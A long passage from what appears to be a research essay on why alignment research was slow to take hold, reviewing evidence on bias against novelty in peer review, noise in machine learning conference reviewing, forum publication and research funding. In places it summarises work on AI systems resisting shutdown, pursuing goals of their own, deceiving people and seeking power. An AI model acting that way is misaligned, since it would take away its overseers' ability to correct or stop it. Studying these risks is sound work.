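*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* estimates that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel, other things equal, a large effect of about one standard deviation. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of this penalty, and among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised scores. An earlier version of the study, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), attributed only a minority of the penalty to a belief that novel projects were less feasible.

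This second result is weaker than the first because the experiment could not randomise novelty. Two evaluators of the same proposal can differ in expertise, but the proposal is equally novel for both, so estimating the effect of novelty means comparing different proposals and adjusting for their other differences. Boudreau and colleagues adjusted for the applicants' publication records, the topic, the length and several other features, but they had this information for only 689 of the 2,130 pairs. At about 14 evaluators per proposal, that is around 50 proposals, and the most novel fifth may have been ten or so. Ten proposals could easily share some weakness that the adjustments missed. Boudreau and colleagues think their checks make this unlikely, but they accept that novel projects may have truly lower expected results, in which case the low scores would be sound judgment rather than bias.

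### Journals that preferred novel manuscripts

Karim Lakhani, one of the researchers behind the grant experiment, also worked on the largest study with evidence against such a bias. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) analysed the review files of 27,323 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals, including many that were rejected. The journals were *Cell* and *Cell Reports* in biology, and 47 in the physical sciences.

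They used an older measure, by Brian Uzzi and colleagues, that also works with pairs of cited journals but looks for rare pairs as well as entirely new ones. For each pair, they compared how often papers had cited both journals with how often this would be expected if citations were shuffled at random. If papers cited a pair 40 times, and shuffling gave 100 on average with a standard deviation of 20, the pair's score would be (40 − 100) / 20 = −3, which is very unusual. A manuscript's novelty depends on the score near the unusual end of its list of pairs (the 10th percentile), and its conventionality depends on the score in the middle. A paper can therefore be high on both if most of its pairs are common and a few are rare.

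Journals accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, against an average acceptance rate of 32%. Most of the preference came from editors, who sent novel manuscripts out for review more often and accepted them 7.0 points more often even when reviewers had been equally enthusiastic. Reviewers showed no strong preference for or against novelty, and they did not disagree more about novel papers.

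Conventionality mattered more for acceptance than novelty did. The most conventional fifth of manuscripts had an acceptance rate 19.9 percentage points higher than the least conventional fifth, although *Cell* went against this pattern. Manuscripts that drew on many different journals relative to their length did worse. The safest paper was therefore a mostly conventional one with a few unusual connections.

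This evidence leaves out many rejected papers. Teplitskiy and colleagues took most reference lists from published versions, so they could usually score a rejected manuscript only if it had been published elsewhere. They are missing about half of the papers that *Cell* rejected, and they could use only 6,785 of 44,350 submissions to the physical science journals. If the most novel rejects were also the least likely to find another journal, the true preference for novelty would be smaller, or might vanish. They had the original manuscripts for some *Cell* submissions, and novelty measured from those also predicted acceptance. That is reassuring, but *Cell* was also the journal most favourable to novelty.

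Wang and colleagues' finding that novel papers end up in journals with lower impact factors seems to conflict with the finding that editors favour such papers. Authors may be aiming lower than they need to. The two studies also measured different things. Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues (2019), in *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?*, compared both kinds of score with the opinions of experts who had recommended and labelled 23,206 biomedical papers. An increase of one standard deviation in the Uzzi-type score was associated with 7.5% more "new finding" labels and 59% more labels for a novel drug target. The same increase in the Wang score was associated with about 4% fewer of each label.

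That favours the measure used in the journal study, but Bornmann and colleagues' test of the Wang measure has a problem. They report scores as low as −152.86, but the formula cannot give a negative number, because citation counts are never negative and the cosine similarity therefore lies between 0 and 1. Their calculation must have departed from the published method. The Uzzi-type score is also in doubt, because *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026) reports that a measure based on a paper's text matched expert labels better than the reference-based one.

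### Whether both results can be true

A panel that scores a proposal has to guess what the research will find, while a journal's reviewers can read the results. Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, built a mathematical model of this difference. They assume that scientists value research that changes beliefs. The value of an experiment is then

Σ (probability of each outcome × value of the change in beliefs it causes)

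with the sum running over the possible outcomes. The answer depends on who supplies the probabilities and whose beliefs change.

In their example, an experiment could settle whether there is life on Mars. Of the scientists in the field, 70% are sure there is none and 30% are sure there is. Those who turn out to be wrong value the result at 1, and the rest value it at 0. A researcher who is sure that life exists expects the published result to change the minds of 70% of the field, so she values the experiment at 0.7. But if she needs a grant and the reviewers care only about what they themselves will learn, they value it at 0, because each expects to be proved right. If they care about what the whole field will learn, their average valuation is (0.7 × 0.3) + (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.42.

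The same thing happens when people are less certain. Suppose a researcher gives a 70% chance to some surprising claim and everyone else gives it 20%. Gross and Bergstrom measure error by the squared gap between belief and truth. If a conclusive experiment confirms the claim, the others gain (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and if it refutes the claim they gain 0.2² = 0.04. The expected value is then:

- for the researcher: 0.7 × 0.64 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.46
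- for a grant panel: 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16

A question on which the panel was evenly split would be worth 0.25 to both the panel and the researcher. The panel would rather fund that question than the surprising claim the researcher prefers to test. If she still manages to run her experiment and it works, the finished paper will be worth the full 0.64 to its reviewers.

Under this model, reviewers could mark down novel proposals and welcome novel manuscripts without being inconsistent. Teplitskiy and colleagues offer the model as an explanation for their result. It fits, but nobody has shown that it is the right explanation. The grant experiment and the journal study also differed in field, in their measures and in how much data they had on rejected submissions. In addition, the model is about surprise, while both studies measured unusual combinations, and a proposal can combine unusual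 keywords and still have a predictable result.

If the model is right, the low scores for novel proposals may not reflect bias. The panel in the example has nothing against new ideas, but gives the claim a 20% chance and reasons correctly from there. Whether the resulting score is fair to the researcher depends on whether 20% was a sensible estimate, which is a question about the subject rather than reviewers' attitudes to novelty.

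The model also predicts that researchers with very unpopular views will do little better with finished work than with a proposal unless their experiment is conclusive, because people who are almost certain of the answer will dismiss a surprising result as a fluke. But Gross and Bergstrom compare questions of equal importance, and they note that high stakes can justify testing an unlikely idea, as with a credible antiviral drug during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many alignment researchers made the same kind of argument for their own subject. It works only if reviewers agree about the stakes and find the idea credible enough to test.

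### Two imagined alignment papers

None of this evidence comes specifically from machine learning. It can safely be applied to alignment only if alignment papers are novel in the way these studies measured. Two imagined papers from about 2016 illustrate the difficulty.

The first paper describes an experiment in which a program is trained by ordinary reinforcement learning in a simple simulated world. The experiment tests whether the program learns to stop people from pressing its off switch. *A Review on the Novelty Measurements of Academic Papers* (Zhao and Zhang, 2025) lists new questions, methods, results and theories among the kinds of novelty that scholars have distinguished. This paper has a new question but a familiar method, and it would cite the same journals and conferences as hundreds of other papers on reinforcement learning. It would almost certainly contain no new pairs, so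 its Wang score would be zero. Its Uzzi-type score would be low and its conventionality high. A keyword measure might detect the new question, but only if the keyword list already had a term for it.

This paper is not novel by the two reference-based measures, so evidence that reviewers punish novelty would give no reason to expect them to punish it. If the pattern at the 49 journals carried over, its conventional references would help it. Reviewers might still call it original or unoriginal, depending on whether they looked at the new problem it defines or the existing components it combines. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) quotes ICLR 2026 reviews in which one reviewer praises a paper for defining a "completely new" problem and another criticises a different paper as an "integration of existing components".

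The second paper is conceptual, with no experiment. Its author argues from decision theory and the philosophy of action that almost any capable agent would have a reason to avoid being switched off. Suppose it cites three machine learning journals and three philosophy journals, which makes 15 pairs, nine of them across the two fields. If five of the nine were new, each with a cosine similarity of 0.1, the score would be 5 × 0.9 = 4.5. That would be in the top tenth of articles from 2001 with any new pair. The Uzzi-type score would probably also be high. Crossing fields does not guarantee a high score, since Wang and colleagues found that fewer than 8% of cross-disciplinary pairs were new.

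But a real conceptual paper on alignment from that period might well have cited books, technical reports and posts on LessWrong. Wang and colleagues' measure counts none of these, and they left out any article that cited fewer than two indexed journals. They also counted a new pair of journals only if another paper used it again within three years, so an argument that everyone ignored would score zero. Relaxing that rule did not change their main results. But the measure is most likely to miss the most neglected papers, which is a serious flaw because it is meant to reveal neglect.

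Text-based measures avoid some of these problems. In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) scored ICLR submissions by how far their content lay from the average of earlier papers in their field. Both imagined papers could count as novel by this measure, the second probably more so. Ibrahim and colleagues also used a measure based on unusual pairs of cited venues, and they considered both measures too contested for either to settle any conclusion alone.

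If the second paper counts as novel, the evidence about its prospects is mixed. The journal study suggests that its unusual combinations would help it and its lack of conventional ones would hurt it. The citation study suggests that it would be recognized slowly, and more by other fields than by its own. The only evidence from machine learning itself is a hint in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) that ICLR reviewers underestimated how much some papers that bridged topics would later change research.

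The second paper has a further disadvantage, which has little to do with novelty. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, finished research does better than a proposal because its results can persuade people who doubted it. A conceptual paper without a proof has no such results, so its reviewers must judge it much as a panel judges a proposal, by how plausible the claim already seems to them. Someone who thought the off-switch argument far-fetched before reading the paper could easily still think so afterwards. If the first paper's program did learn to protect its switch, that reader would at least have a result to explain.

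A reviewer who rejected the second paper for lack of evidence might also have rejected an equally speculative essay on a familiar subject. Testing for bias against novelty would require comparing how reviewers treated speculative essays on familiar and unfamiliar subjects. That would have been hard in machine learning in 2016, when the main conferences published few essays of any kind.

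## Peer review at machine learning conferences: rejected papers and papers never submitted

Hiring and tenure committees look for papers at the main conferences, so reviewers who disliked alignment papers could have held back the whole subject. For this to explain the delay, three things have to be true:

1. Alignment researchers submitted papers to these conferences.
2. Reviewers rejected them more often than comparable papers on other subjects.
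3. The rejections turned researchers away from alignment.

Comparable papers are of the same quality and kind, so an essay without experiments should be compared with another essay.

Anyone can look up which papers a conference accepted, but NeurIPS and ICML have kept most of their rejections private. ICLR, by contrast, posts rejected papers and their reviews on OpenReview, a public website.

### What became of six early papers

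In 2016 NeurIPS accepted *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, and three professors there. The paper describes a game between a person and a robot. Both are scored on how well they achieve the person's goal, but only the person knows the goal, so the robot does best by learning it. A year later NeurIPS accepted *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. They trained programs by asking people which of two short clips of behaviour they preferred, a method companies later used to tune chatbots.

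Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, a smaller peer-reviewed conference, accepted *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a paper on the off-switch problem, in 2016. In it, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford worked out how to keep some learning programs from learning to avoid interruption. Its acceptance is evidence against the claim that reviewers that year had no patience for such work.

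Two other well-known papers, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), don't appear in any conference's proceedings. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, argues that training could produce a model with a goal of its own that happens to fit the training examples but not the inputs that come after training. They released it as a preprint and as a series of posts on the Alignment Forum. Both papers are several times longer than the eight pages NeurIPS then allowed, and neither reports a new experiment, so their authors probably didn't write them for a conference.

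*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, is also mostly conceptual. It argues that systems trained with current methods could learn to deceive people and seek power. ICLR accepted it for its 2024 conference.

| Paper | First public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | 2016 | Accepted, NeurIPS 2016 |
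| *Safely Interruptible Agents* | 2016 | Accepted, Uncertainty in AI 2016 |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | 2016 | Preprint only |
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* | 2017 | Accepted, NeurIPS 2017 |
| *Risks from Learned Optimization* | 2019 | Preprint and forum posts only |
| *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* | 2022 | Accepted, ICLR 2024 |

None of the six papers is known to have been rejected, though Ngo and colleagues' paper was accepted a year and a half after the preprint appeared and could have been rejected in between. The list can't be used to estimate an acceptance rate, because these papers were chosen for being famous. A paper rejected in 2016 and then forgotten would not be on it. But reviewers clearly did not reject alignment papers routinely, at least when the papers contained mathematics or experiments.

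### How much rejection could explain

The counts of accepted papers limit how much reviewers could have directly reduced the number of safety papers published. In 2019 the three main conferences accepted 2,701 papers, of which nine were about safety. If the conferences accepted a quarter of submissions, they received about 10,800. If safety papers were accepted at the same rate, the nine came from about 36 submissions.

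If strong bias had led reviewers to accept safety papers at half the usual rate, the nine accepted papers would have come from about 72 submissions, still less than 1% of the total. Fair reviewers would have accepted 18 of them, which would have raised safety's share of the programme from 0.3% to 0.7%, compared with 8.3% in 2026.

If rejection alone explained that gap, safety papers would have made up the same 8.3% of submissions in 2019, or about 900 papers, and reviewers would have rejected 99% of them. ICLR's share of those papers would be public on OpenReview. Most of the shortfall must therefore have arisen before peer review. Reviewers could still be indirectly responsible if a few early rejections, or stories about them, persuaded many people not to submit.

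### Two committees for the same papers

Researchers who complain about rejection often say that reviewing is a lottery. NeurIPS has measured this twice, by sending the same papers to two committees that worked independently. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, gives the results of both experiments. In 2014 the committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. In 2021 they disagreed about 203 of 882, or 23%. The 2021 decisions were as follows:

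| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejected | 96 | 580 |

The committees disagreed on 23% of papers, a rate that is low mainly because both rejected most papers. The second committee rejected more than half of the 206 papers that the first accepted. If both had picked the same numbers of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 35% and agreed to accept about 46 papers instead of 99. Reviewing was therefore much better than chance but far from reliable. The committees were more consistent in rejecting papers, since the second also rejected 580 of the 676 papers that the first rejected.

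In both years, the other committee would also have accepted about half of the accepted papers. An alignment researcher whose paper NeurIPS rejected in 2016 could therefore have learned little from the decision, particularly if the paper was close to the acceptance threshold. Researchers in 2016 may not have understood this.

### Noise in ICLR reviewing

Nobody has repeated the experiment at ICLR, but two studies from 2026 use ICLR's public scores to estimate what the result would be. Huang used 134,912 reviews of 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025. The method treats the variation in scores that a paper's reviewers share as quality and the variation on which they differ as noise. Huang then simulated two committees for every paper and estimated that they would disagree on 20% to 25% of decisions. These figures are probably a little low. When Huang tested the method against the 2021 experiment,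 counting only papers that reached a decision, it estimated 21.9% disagreement, while the true figure was 26.6%.

*An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) uses the scores reviewers gave before any discussion to estimate that the correlation between two underlying readings of the same paper fell from 0.27 for the 2023 conference to 0.19 for 2027. In its simulations, the chance of rejection for a paper in the top tenth by quality rose from one in eight in 2023 to one in four in 2027. If the 2027 conference were run again with new reviewers, 47% of the accepted papers would be accepted again.

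At least up to 2025, reviewers were as careful as before and disagreed about any one paper roughly as much. But fewer papers stood out, so the same level of disagreement decided the outcome for more of them. Most of the damage to peer review in 2027 came from using a coarser rating scale and fewer reviews per paper.

First-round review scores became less informative in the same years that safety papers multiplied, which is too late to explain the slow start. Huang found no robust trend in the instability of decisions between 2017 and 2025, and the final scores that Arbuzov and colleagues examined had no detectable trend in noise from 2018 to 2025.

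### Why noise does not single out a topic

Noise in reviewing moves every paper's chance of acceptance towards the conference average, which hurts strong papers and helps weak ones on any topic. If alignment papers were as good as the rest, noise alone would not change the expected number accepted, because reviewers would, on average, accept one weaker alignment paper by chance for each good one they rejected by chance.

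The studies of noise also can't detect a prejudice that reviewers share. Arbuzov and colleagues define a paper's quality as whatever its reviewers share. If most reviewers in 2016 had thought alignment silly, they would have agreed in giving alignment papers low scores, and both ICLR methods would have recorded that agreement as low quality. Two NeurIPS committees would likewise have agreed to reject the papers. The disagreement rate is therefore not evidence of whether reviewers were fair to a subject or biased against it.

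Noise can still harm some authors more than others. If each paper has an even chance at each conference and the decisions are independent, a laboratory with six papers has a 1 in 64 chance of getting none accepted. For a doctoral student with one paper and one deadline left before applying for jobs, that chance is 1 in 2. People entering alignment from philosophy, mathematics or a small nonprofit were more often in the student's position. Noise would then shrink the field if a rejection was more likely to drive someone out than an acceptance was to draw someone in. That is plausible for people with little money and no supervisor, but nobody has measured the effect.

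Newcomers may also have known less about how to get a paper accepted. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon et al., 2025) studied 28,358 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025. Papers did better when their authors wrote clearly, posted a preprint and submitted at least a week early, and borderline papers did better when authors answered reviewers quickly and at length. These correlations may not be causal, since an experienced group is likely to do all of this and also to produce better research.

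Jung and colleagues also found that borderline papers fared worse when their reviewers disagreed, but the effect looks small. In Huang's model of ICLR decisions, an extra point of spread in a paper's scores lowers its chance of acceptance about as much as a drop of 0.04 points in the average. A paper that split its reviewers, as one on a contentious subject such as alignment might, would therefore suffer far more from the low scores than from the disagreement.

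### ICLR's novelty ratings

Machine learning reviewers seem to favor new ideas, judging by one set of figures. In 2022 and 2023, ICLR asked reviewers to rate each paper's technical novelty and significance on a separate scale. In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) compared the 100 highest-rated papers with the 100 lowest-rated, using only papers on which the reviewers closely agreed. ICLR had accepted 88 of the high group and rejected 99 of the low group. On a second scale, for empirical novelty, it had accepted 95 of the high group and rejected 99 of the low group.

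This is weak evidence of how reviewers treat an unfamiliar topic. The sample contains only papers at the extremes, where everyone agreed, and a paper on a strange subject would more likely have fallen in the middle, where reviewers disagreed. The scale also combined novelty and significance, so a reviewer who liked a paper for any reason could easily rate it higher.

Liu and Zhai found direct signs of this mixing. They ran eight automated novelty systems on the same papers, and only one came close to matching the reviewers' ratings, with a correlation of 0.69. That system is meant to compare a paper with related earlier work, but when Liu and Zhai gave it the earlier work for a different, randomly chosen paper, the correlation was still 0.68. Its scores apparently reflected the general quality of the title and abstract. Among accepted papers alone, its correlation with the reviewers' ratings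 disappeared, which suggests that those ratings largely separated papers the reviewers thought good from papers they thought bad.

A paper can address a new topic without using a new technique, so a reviewer who found the question in the imagined off-switch experiment fascinating could still have given the paper a low mark for technical novelty.

### Papers that nobody submitted

Many alignment researchers chose not to use conferences at all. David Krueger urged some of them to do so, and described the replies in a post on the Alignment Forum, *Publish or perish* (Krueger, 2023). These were people working on AI safety outside both universities and the large companies. They gave three reasons:

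- Everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.
- They did not know how to write machine learning papers.
- They were too busy, and nobody wanted to do it.

Nobody in this account complains of being rejected. Krueger called it a "stylized recounting" of a few conversations, so we can't tell from it how common each reason was. The conversations also took place around 2022, after most of the delay. The second reason is ambiguous, because someone who doesn't know how to write for a conference may well expect its reviewers to reject the paper. In that case, peer review kept the paper out even though it was never submitted.

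Krueger suspected that people also left work unpublished because this gave them a "moat", since newcomers would have to ask them about it and no better-qualified rival would refute it. Several commenters disagreed. One pointed out that anyone can follow a link to a forum post. Another thought the stated reasons were the real ones, and that people who don't publish give up citations and risk losing credit for their ideas. Krueger replied that the effect could exist without anyone intending it. The moat explanation is hard to test, and reluctance to do tedious work explains the same behaviour with fewer assumptions.

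Some researchers defended not submitting their work for peer review. One, who had worked on alignment full time for two years without writing a peer-reviewed paper, argued in the same discussion with Krueger that preparing conference papers could halve the research some people did, or do worse if it changed what they chose to work on. This researcher thought a blog post in ordinary language would take far less time and might reach as many machine learning researchers, and that people like Krueger, with jobs in computer science departments, would pass the good ideas on. A former neuroscientist who commented on *Publish or perish* preferred forums to journals because forum readers respond publicly within days, while journal referees take months and write in private.

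Speed has become a more pressing reason not to submit as AI has advanced. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". But waiting for a decision need not delay the research, since nearly everyone in machine learning posts a preprint first. The main burden is the writing, because turning notes into a paper that strangers can follow takes weeks.

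Papers on conventional machine learning subjects sometimes go unwritten too. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025), which calls for a conference track for refutations, describes a researcher who found that a new training method had looked good only because its inventors had badly tuned the method they compared it with. The researcher thought the field would not value a paper about this and wrote about it only on Twitter. Conferences had no obvious place for that kind of contribution or for a long conceptual argument about AI, so researchers could reasonably decide not to write either kind of paper.

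### The price of a separate literature

The nonprofits' work was missing from conference proceedings because they published it on forums. Professors could still have started alignment research without any help from LessWrong. Forum publication therefore explains why they worked on other things only if it kept the ideas from reaching them, or made the ideas look bad to those who did encounter them.

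Some alignment work was probably rejected by conferences, and some was probably never submitted. A doctoral student who looks for related work in conference proceedings will not find a forum post, and a supervisor may not accept one as a foundation for a thesis. Forum posts often used vocabulary familiar only to readers who had followed years of earlier discussion. Krueger wrote that unsupported claims on LessWrong led some established academics to dismiss its users as confident and ignorant, which adds to the subject's stigma.

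The explanation fits the years before 2016 better than the years after. That year, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, written in ordinary machine learning terms, spread widely as a preprint, and *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* appeared in the NeurIPS proceedings, so by 2018 a machine learning professor who ignored alignment had probably heard of it.

The separation also hurt alignment researchers. Transformer reports that specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing methods the specialists already have. It also quotes researchers who compare studies of scheming by AI systems with the attempts to teach apes language some fifty years ago, when small, close-knit teams read too much into what they saw. One of Krueger's commenters, who wrote for both journals and forums, warned that it is easy to mistake a post for progress when a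 referee would quickly see that it repeats older work or is half thought out.

Conference review would not have fixed all of this. Schaeffer and colleagues list prominent papers that reviewers accepted, and sometimes honoured, before other researchers found serious faults in them. For example, critics of a prize-winning ICML 2022 paper reported that its privacy method was no better than a naive alternative. Reviewers have only a few weeks and seldom rerun experiments.

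Checks stronger than peer review are scarce in alignment research. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main claim. Navaie coded the papers alone and had no comparison group. Ten ordinary machine learning papers might have done no better, so the result is weak evidence of how much harm publishing on forums has done.

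### A journal for alignment

In 2026 some researchers launched the Alignment Journal to give alignment research its own peer-reviewed venue. It started with eight senior editors and seven advisers, some at universities such as MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon and others at nonprofits and companies. Hadfield-Menell is an editor, and Paul Christiano, the first author of the paper on human preferences, is an adviser. Two philanthropic funds paid for the launch, and NTT Research, a company laboratory, gave support in kind. The journal first invited submissions from selected authors and planned to open them to everyone in October 2026.

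Its editors want claims that would still matter after "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark", such as a theorem, an impossibility result or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". They welcome negative results and do not require strict novelty. They intend to reject without review most benchmark papers, capability tests that add no theory, and agenda-setting essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution.

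*Risks from Learned Optimization* would fit these rules well. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is an agenda with no theorem, so it might have needed justification. The paper on human preferences, which mainly showed that a training method worked, would have been better suited to NeurIPS, where it was published. The editors have evidently concluded that conferences serve experimental alignment work well enough but conceptual work badly. That matches what happened to the six early papers, though a count of rejections would be better evidence than the editors' opinion. Authors must also post a preprint before they submit, so other researchers can read the work while the journal reviews it.

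### The acceptance rates that would settle the question

A yearly comparison of acceptance rates for alignment papers and comparable papers is missing, but somebody could now make one for ICLR. Huang's data include 17,426 rejected papers and 7,474 withdrawn ones, which a language model could sort by topic, as one did for the accepted papers. The comparison should count withdrawn papers as failures. Arbuzov and colleagues found that authors withdrew 56% of the lowest-scoring tenth of papers in 2025, so leaving out withdrawn papers would inflate the acceptance rate of any topic whose authors withdrew low-scoring papers more readily.

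The comparison would then have to separate the effect of a paper's subject from that of its form. If ICLR accepted 15% of alignment papers and 30% of all papers, reviewers might have been biased against alignment. But if it also accepted only 15% of conceptual papers on other subjects, and most of the alignment papers were conceptual, the lower rate might reflect their form instead. Equal acceptance rates for alignment papers and other papers of the same form would refute the claim that reviewers singled out alignment, unless the alignment papers were better.

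The small number of early alignment submissions would make it hard to tell whether reviewers were biased against them. Suppose that ICLR received 40 alignment papers between 2017 and 2019 and accepted them at the same 30% rate as other papers. The expected number of acceptances would be 12, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 6 to 18. If reviewers accepted alignment papers at half the normal rate, the expected number would be 6, so even a bias that large might go unnoticed. A gap in acceptance rates would be easier to detect in later years, but less relevant to the slow uptake, because the subject was growing fast by then.

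Testing whether rejection drove people away from alignment research requires different data. Because reviewing is noisy, luck largely decides which papers near the acceptance threshold get in, so authors just above and just below it should be similar. If those just below later wrote fewer alignment papers, the rejection itself was probably the cause. The same comparison in other subjects would show whether alignment authors were more easily discouraged than others. People who expected rejection and never submitted would be missing from all of these figures, and counting them would require surveying researchers.

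## Research grants and who paid for alignment work

A researcher can post a rejected paper online, but cannot pay a doctoral student to help with the next one unless somebody provides the money. That suggests a financial explanation for the delay:

1. Academics work on subjects for which they can get grants.
2. Public funders offered little for alignment.
3. Companies and nonprofits did not depend on public funders, so they could start without them.

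Companies and nonprofits had their own money, but private donors could also pay universities, and some did, so a shortage of public grants did not necessarily mean a shortage of grants overall. Public funders could have held alignment research back either by not inviting proposals on it or by giving low scores to those submitted to their general competitions.

### How far grants steer research

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a biologist in Utah, asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. The NIH gave him the grant, and he put almost all his effort into the third project, which worked. When he applied for renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

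Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) open *Incentives and Creativity* with this story, which they suspect is unusual. Capecchi believed that the NIH would have cut off his funding if he had failed to get strong results in time. A machine learning professor with a general grant in 2016 had much the same freedom and risk. No agency would have stopped a student from testing whether a program learns to protect its off switch, but the professor would still have needed results on the promised work to win the next grant.

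Many scientists say that funders constrain their research. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) cites a survey of researchers supported by Fast Grants, a quick funding scheme set up during the COVID-19 pandemic, in which 78% said they would change their research significantly if the demands of grant agencies did not hold them back. These researchers may be more frustrated than most, since they sought out an unconventional funder, and it is easy to say that one would be bolder with unrestricted money.

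Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso studied what scientists did with funding from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder. The institute appoints biologists for about five years and usually renews them at least once. The first review is lenient, and anyone the institute drops gets two more years of support. Because it funds "people, not projects", scientists can abandon work that isn't succeeding. A standard NIH grant lasts three to five years, pays for a specified project and is hard to renew after a failure.

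Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes who still had to rely on other funders, especially the NIH. They gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled the appointees. They estimate that a Hughes appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39% and the number of papers in the most-cited 1% by 96%. Appointees also published 35% more papers that did worse in citations than anything they had published before, and their work used newer keywords.

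The flops are weaker evidence of risk-taking than they look. Since total output rose by 39%, the share of papers that flopped hardly changed (1.35 / 1.39 = 0.97), while the share that were top papers rose by about 41% (1.96 / 1.39 = 1.41). The institute also gave its scientists generous budgets and prestige. It picked them for their promise, and weighting can only partly correct for that selection. The science blog Nintil called the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and expressed doubt that the model would work beyond a small elite.

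If the result carries over to computer science, a few professors with long, unconditional funding might have tried alignment sooner, though they might just as easily have tried one of many other new subjects.

### How public funders judge unusual applicants

The European Research Council (ERC) should have been a good place to seek funding for an unusual idea. The European Union set it up in 2007 to support "high risk/high gain" research in all fields, with grants averaging €2 million over five years. *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022) used 10,036 applications from 2007 to 2013 to test whether ERC panels chose people with a record of risky work.

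Veugelers and colleagues could not read the proposals, so they used the novelty of each applicant's earlier papers as a proxy for risk. They reused their own measure of novelty, which is based on pairs of journals that had not been cited together before. An applicant counted as novel if at least one of their papers from the previous five years ranked in the top 1% of its field for novelty, and about 14% of applicants did. The researchers then adjusted for the number of papers, field, country, gender, career stage and year.

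Their statistical model, a probit, gives coefficients rather than percentage points. For an applicant who would otherwise have a 10% chance, which is close to the ERC's overall success rate, the adjusted chance is

Φ(−1.28 + coefficient)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ(−1.28) is 10%. The coefficients then translate as follows:

| Record over the previous five years | Coefficient | Chance of a grant |
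|---|---|---|
| No highly novel or highly cited paper | 0 | 10% |
| Highly novel paper only | −0.180 | 7% |
| Highly cited paper only | 0.457 | 20% |
| Both | 0.257 | 15% |

Applicants with a very novel paper were about a quarter less likely to win a grant than similar applicants without one, whether or not they were also highly cited. Veugelers and colleagues quote a European Research Council panel member who warned applicants not to be "fooled" by the council's slogan and to remember feasibility.

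Yet the raw success rates show no strong overall bias. The penalty appears only after adjustment, and adjusting for citations barely changes it (the coefficient moves from −0.194 to −0.190). Adjusting for the number of papers probably matters more. Prolific applicants win more grants and have had more chances to write something very novel, which would hide a penalty in the raw figures. The result therefore depends on comparing applicants with equally long publication lists, which is a reasonable comparison.

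The penalty was larger for early-career applicants. It was also larger in the life sciences than in the physical sciences and engineering, which include computer science and where established applicants suffered no significant penalty. The published version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025), adds that applicants outside the top host institutions fared worse. If the pattern held for alignment, a new professor at a less famous university would probably have faced a larger penalty than an established professor at Berkeley.

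Early-career researchers who reached the ERC's second stage but were then rejected were less likely to publish highly novel papers over the next five years, while those who won grants became slightly more likely to. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that the rejected applicants had learned that novelty was not rewarded. This is some of the better evidence that academics adjust their work to funders, but the effect disappeared under a looser definition of novelty and did not appear among established researchers.

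### Novel scientists who applied anyway

A funder that dislikes unusual work might also discourage the people who do it from applying. Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2021), in *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?*, could check this because their data included scientists who never applied. They studied Sinergia, a Swiss scheme that funds teams of established scientists to attempt breakthroughs, from 2008 to 2012. They counted a scientist as novel if one of that scientist's papers from the previous three years had cited a new combination of two journals that at least 20 later articles also cited together.

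Scientists who did novel research made up 17% of applicants but only 5% of the 15,121 active scientists in Switzerland who did not apply. Differences in seniority and number of publications account for most of that gap. After adjusting for such differences, Ayoubi and colleagues found that novelty raised the chance of applying in a given year by 0.32 percentage points, from a base of about 2.2%. The effect is small, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if these scientists were discouraged from applying.

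The Swiss National Science Foundation funded 114 of 255 applications. Other things equal, applications led by a novel scientist scored 0.70 points lower on a six-point scale and were 31 percentage points less likely to be funded. The published percentages imply that only about 35 applications had a novel leader and that about ten of these were funded, a success rate of 29% against 47% for the rest. With so few cases, a handful of different decisions would change these results considerably. Teams with just a few novel members were at no clear disadvantage.

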